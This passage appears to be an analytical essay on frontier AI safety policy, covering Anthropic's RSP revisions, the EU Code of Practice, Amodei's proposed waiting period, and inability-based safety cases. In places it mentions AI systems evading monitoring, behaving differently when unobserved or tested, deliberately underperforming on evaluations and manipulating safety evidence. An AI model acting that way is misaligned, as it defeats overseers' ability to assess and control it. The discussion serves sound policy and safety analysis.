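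The same evidence weakens Anthropic's former rule. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* notes that the fourfold trigger left out improvements made after the main training, so reinforcement learning came under the six-month trigger. The policy therefore used elapsed time to track the gains that Kaplan now emphasizes.

Kaplan's alternative combines a score for the finished system, tests of whether the system can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. This approach comes closer to measuring the danger itself, but it gives developers more to dispute than a single number would.

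### What replaced the fixed interval

Anthropic dropped the old structure in February 2026. Under version 3 of its policy, it publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI. These reports assess the overall danger from Anthropic's systems. A summary page, *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, states that if a new system is "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, Anthropic must also publish a discussion of how this changes the risks.

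The new trigger refers to capability itself, which is what matters, but somebody has to judge what counts as significant. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defends this kind of flexibility on the grounds that the company cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a system has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It therefore recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, preferably to an outside body with the power to reject it. Anthropic concedes that companies may disagree about what a good argument is, and says it cannot commit to following its recommendations for the whole industry if competitors don't.

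GovAI thinks it better to be honest about such constraints than to maintain promises that a company won't keep. It values the added transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It also fears that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### The European code

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's chapter on safety and security requires a safety margin whenever a developer decides that a serious risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements in capability after the assessment, tests that failed to reveal everything the system can do, and people getting around the safeguards.

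These are sensible items to include in U, but the Code gives no number for the margin and no minimum for M/U. An inspector can check whether a wing holds 1.5 times its limit load, but an "appropriate" margin leaves much to the developer's judgment. Still, a fixed number would be hard to defend for AI, which has no record comparable to the decades of flying that support the factor of 1.5. It is also unclear what unit a regulator should use for the margin, and a large margin in the wrong quantity would protect nobody, as with the strut.

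The Code is more specific about when a developer may rely on earlier tests. A system counts as "similarly safe or safer" relative to a tested one for a given risk if it meets three conditions. The developer must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. Its scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher, apart from negligible or harmless differences. There must also be no known difference in design, capabilities, behavioural tendencies, tools or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk. A system that qualifies can skip some requirements, such as independent external evaluation.

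This rule mostly keeps developers inside the validation domain. It is useful for a smaller or cheaper version of a tested system, but a next-generation system with clearly better scores would fail the second condition. The rule's weak point is the word "known", because a developer does not know about differences it has not measured. For example, two systems can have the same score on a chemistry benchmark but behave differently when they suspect nobody is watching.

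### Waiting before the next step

In the November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposed five principles for legislation, including a limit on how soon a new system may help build its successors (Amodei, 2026). A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a system with significantly greater capabilities to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

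Amodei wants to prevent a loop in which AI systems build better systems without human understanding. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

The wait is counted from the end of training, so it covers more progress when progress is faster. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. The table uses the policy's example of ninefold growth a year, and 81-fold growth a year for the doubled rate.

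| Interval | Growth in effective compute at the normal rate | At double the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 60 days | 1.4 times | 2.1 times |
| 90 days | 1.7 times | 3.0 times |
| Six months | 3 times | 9 times |

A 60- to 90-day wait at the faster rate would therefore keep the systems used for research about a factor of two or three behind the newest one. If tests are six months apart, the same acceleration raises the change between them from threefold to ninefold. Progress has also sped up outside Anthropic. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, so any fixed interval covers more change than it used to.

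Critics think the proposed wait is too short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that waiting 60 days after each new system would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by about four months, and waiting 14 days would delay it by about five weeks. The delays would be this short because research would continue with the best system already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months.

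The two estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent because both come from the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up AI research. That model extrapolates well beyond the data, so its form is uncertain. Lifland describes the results as medians of wide distributions.

Lifland supports the wait as a first step but wants a longer one, and would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research than block systems at capability thresholds. Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, comparing AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down is no substitute for stopping. Amodei thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose the benefits. He believes developers can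 build AI safely if they go slowly enough.

A test pilot who waited 90 days between speed increases without checking the damping would be no safer. Amodei's other principles, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block dangerous systems, would supply some of what a delay alone lacks. But nobody yet has an equivalent of damping for AI, a measurement that reliably worsens before a system becomes dangerous. Small-scale cheating might be one, but it is less useful as a warning if systems behave better when they recognize a test. Without such a measurement, the comparison to fog is fair, and how long to wait is largely a guess.

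### Arguments from inability

A safety case has to specify which version of the system it covers, what tools the system has, who can use the system and which harms the case rules out. The simplest kind is an argument that the system could not cause those harms even if it or its user tried.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out such an argument for cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways a system could help an attacker, then designs test tasks that stand in for the difficult steps. The developer gives the system good tools and instructions and tries hard to get it to succeed. If the system still fails at tasks easier than a real attack, the developer can argue that it would fail at the attack too.

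This argument is useful because it doesn't require the system to be honest or well-intentioned, which is much harder to establish. It does require tests that bring out everything the system can do, and they might fail to do so because the system deliberately performs badly or because the testers don't find the best way to use it. An Anthropic employee acknowledged the second problem in the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, saying that the company's tests had brought out significantly less than its systems could do. The employee argued that the risk was still low because the systems were far from the dangerous thresholds. That reasoning relies on a safety margin, and it is reasonable as long as the margin remains.

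The simple argument that a system is safe because it lacks a capability may not hold for long. Under version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic could rule out its two thresholds for automated AI research by showing that a system could not carry out a wide range of software tasks that take a person between 2 and 8 hours. Nine months later, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Its horizon for 80% success was only a little over an hour, so the exact date is debatable, but the argument had clearly stopped working or was about to.

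The nuclear laboratories' ratio of margin to uncertainty (M/U) gives a rough way to anticipate this. Suppose a developer's case depends on a system having a 50% horizon below 40 hours, a working week. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, which is 1.7 doublings below the limit. But its 95% interval extends to 66 hours, 2.5 doublings above the estimate, so M/U is 0.7 and the margin was already too small on the day of the test.

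Even if the 12-hour figure were exact, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would use up the margin in about six months, so a developer that retested every six months would find this out only as the case expired. If the true horizon were 24 hours, the margin would last less than three months. The post *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* accepts that Anthropic was right to release Opus 4.6 but argues that Anthropic's assessment process was breaking down and was not on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5.

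A developer would need an upper bound on a future system's capabilities to argue from inability. If Kaplan is right, pretraining loss gives only a lower bound, and the forecasts of time horizons differ by large factors after two years. The developer can instead defend a conditional claim. The case might cover any successor that gets no new tools and scores no higher than a stated level on named tests. It might expire on a fixed date or as soon as a system passes one of the tests. Others can check whether a successor meets these conditions, but the case doesn't cover one that doesn't meet them.

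For such a successor, the developer has to argue from how the system behaves in tests, with all the difficulties of predicting behaviour above the tested level. Under Anthropic's current policy, the recommended case against sabotage may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations", but as the risk becomes harder to rule out, it will probably also need other support, such as evidence that systems lack the tendency to deceive or sabotage. Once AI dramatically accelerates AI research, a threshold that Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed, the policy calls for very high standards of evidence. Developers should then consider carefully whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.
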